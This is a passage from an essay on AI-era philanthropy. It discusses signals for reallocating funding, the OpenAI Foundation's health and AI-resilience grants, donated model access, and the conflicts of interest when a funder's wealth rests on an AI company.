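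Events are better signals than forecasts for when to reallocate funding. A funder that reorganised its grants each time the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in 2026 would have done so three times in eight months. An event such as the automation of AI research happens only once, though it is harder to confirm, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic shows.

Nobody can rely on a clear signal arriving in time. In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that people probably won't resolve their uncertainty until transformative AI is upon them, when they will only have time for hasty reactions. Signals can't replace hedging. They are most useful for responses that take days or weeks, such as releasing a reserve. A team has to begin a two-year switch before the signal arrives.

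### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation supports both healthcare and protection against AI's dangers. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. According to the filing, the foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares at the end of 2025, and gave away about $41 million that year.

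*OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the Foundation committed $25 billion in October 2025, without a time frame, to curing diseases and to AI resilience, which means helping society cope with the risks of AI. In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including early payments towards the $25 billion. Jobs are only one of several purposes of the $1 billion, despite the headline on Beaty's article.

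The three health areas are Alzheimer's disease, public data for health, and diseases that kill or disable many people but receive too little money. The resilience programme began with AI's effects on children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. Zaremba, who heads the programme, later added computer security in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He wants much of the money for this to go to organisations that can't afford the defences large companies can buy.

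| Announced in 2026 | Grants | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Over $100 million to six institutions for Alzheimer's research | The disease is a huge and growing problem, and AI suits its complexity |
| After April | Over $130 million for AI resilience, still being finalised | Protection has to develop alongside AI |
| August | $17.2 million to SecureBio | Detection helps only if it is fast enough for people to respond |
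| September | Over $125 million for open scientific datasets | No single institution has enough reason or capacity to pay for some valuable data |
| October | $50 million to 163 US nonprofits | Trusted local organisations should help shape how communities use AI |
| October | A $50 million programme with the Rockefeller Foundation | AI can help cities improve public services |

The reasons for the first four rows come from Trefethen in *AI for Alzheimer's*; Zaremba; SecureBio; and Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) in *Public Data for Health*. Those for the last two come from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) and the Rockefeller Foundation (2026).

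By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which draws on the New York Times report. The grants in the table total less than half of the $1 billion, so they can't show how the Foundation divides its money between health and resilience. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of what the Foundation owned at the end of 2025.

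The Alzheimer's programme is itself a small portfolio. It funds laboratory experiments on what causes the disease, AI-designed drugs, open datasets, biological markers such as blood tests, and trials of treatments whose patents have expired. Trefethen points out that companies have tested over 100 Alzheimer's drugs in people since 2000 and that almost all failed, so spreading money over several approaches makes sense. The approaches could also start helping patients at very different times. An existing shingles vaccine could help as soon as a trial showed that it protected the brain, while a molecule designed by AI this year would first need laboratory and animal tests, and then years of human trials.

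The case for public data is much like the argument that better AI makes good records more valuable. Mahajan and Trefethen expect many of the remaining medical breakthroughs to come from combining new models with more observations of the world. One grant will fund a test of whether the CTD Commons project can acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, much as Teslo proposed. Another supports open data and competitions for predicting how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. A third will fund measurements of how patients' immune systems respond to targets on hundreds of tumours, to help researchers design personal cancer vaccines.

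Timelines play little part in these explanations. Taylor, Zaremba and Trefethen all mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), but none gives a date for it. Zaremba comes closest, arguing that society will have years to make AI safe, whereas it had decades or millennia with fire and electricity. In a recruitment notice, the OpenAI Foundation says it wants to work with the urgency of a start-up and also build programmes whose progress compounds. That combination would suit AGI arriving either early or late.

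The Foundation's grants don't show when it expects transformative AI either. A funder might pay for Alzheimer's data because it expected transformative AI in 2029 and wanted the new systems to have something to work with, or because it expected transformative AI in 2050 and thought ordinary research would need the data for decades. An outsider would need to know which period each grant is meant to affect, and how the Foundation weights those periods, to compare its spending with the allocation rule.

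### Other funders and AI companies

Coefficient Giving has supported some of the same work. Taylor says that Trefethen oversaw more than $500 million of its science and health grants before he joined the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving also helped pay for SecureBio's earlier expansion of wastewater sequencing, which the OpenAI Foundation is building on. Levin's multipliers draw on a survey that asked Coefficient Giving's staff about timing, but their answers aren't a spending policy.

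The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports companies as well as charities. A company with paying customers can keep growing after the first investment is spent, and if it succeeds, a funder that owns shares in it may get money back to use again. But a company has to sell what its customers will pay for. If hospitals will pay for software that speeds up billing but not for software that catches prescribing errors, a clinic start-up will be under pressure to build the billing software, even if its funder hoped it would work on prescribing errors.

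AI companies can also give away access to their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how OpenAI gives selected developers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, and helps them launch their tools. These include tools for early outbreak detection, screening, and epidemic modelling. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* includes this work in a wider plan that also covers medical countermeasures, earlier warnings, diagnostics, and measuring whether the risk has fallen. The stated aim is to strengthen preparedness before the next biological threat appears, which is a reason to move quickly regardless of when transformative AI arrives.

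Anthropic and OpenAI have each committed $5 million to help mathematicians deal with rapid progress in AI, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). The Simons Foundation will manage the money and decide who receives it. Anthropic says it is contributing because working out how best to use AI in research will take time, effort and resources. Its $5 million includes cash, computing power and access to its Claude models.

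Free access can be worth a lot to a small detection team, but it is hard to compare with cash. The company may value it at the price customers pay, although providing it costs less. A team that builds its software around a free model may also have to pay for that model later. The city programme avoids this problem, since Semana reports that applicants don't have to use OpenAI's products.

### When a funder's wealth depends on AI

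Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI, and Beaty reports that the Foundation's board controls the company, although the Foundation calls itself a separate nonprofit that operates independently. The stake gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer grants that make AI look useful and to avoid ones that might lead to strict limits on it. This doesn't show that any particular grant is bad, since faster pathogen detection, for example, would protect people whoever paid for it.

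The conflict is sharpest in the programme for AI model safety, which is supposed to fund independent tests of models, including OpenAI's own. SecureBio faces a similar problem because it also evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's. SecureBio says it can spend the $17.2 million only on detection, and that the grant doesn't limit what any part of the organisation can research, publish or say. Its evaluation team has separate leadership and budget. These protections are sensible, but they can't remove the hope of another grant. A funder could do more by paying into a common pool and letting people with no stake in any AI company choose the evaluators.

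Grants may also be the smaller part of what the Foundation does. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor whom Beaty quotes, says that people focus on whether the Foundation uses its wealth for charity, but that it is equally important whether OpenAI's products serve humanity. The board could reduce risk more by delaying a dangerous model for a few months than by funding a year of resilience grants, and releasing such a model too early could undo the grants' benefit.

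Wealth that depends on AI also tends to be largest when AI progresses quickly. If progress stalled and OpenAI lost 80% of its value, the Foundation's holdings, worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, would fall to about $33 billion. That would still cover the $25 billion commitment, but a smaller funder with the same kind of wealth might have to cancel its slow projects even though slower AI progress had given them time to produce results. For example, a ten-year study of patients that relies on yearly payments from AI shares could lose its funding in the fifth year if AI progress stalled. The funder could protect its slow projects by selling some shares now or by paying for long projects in advance.
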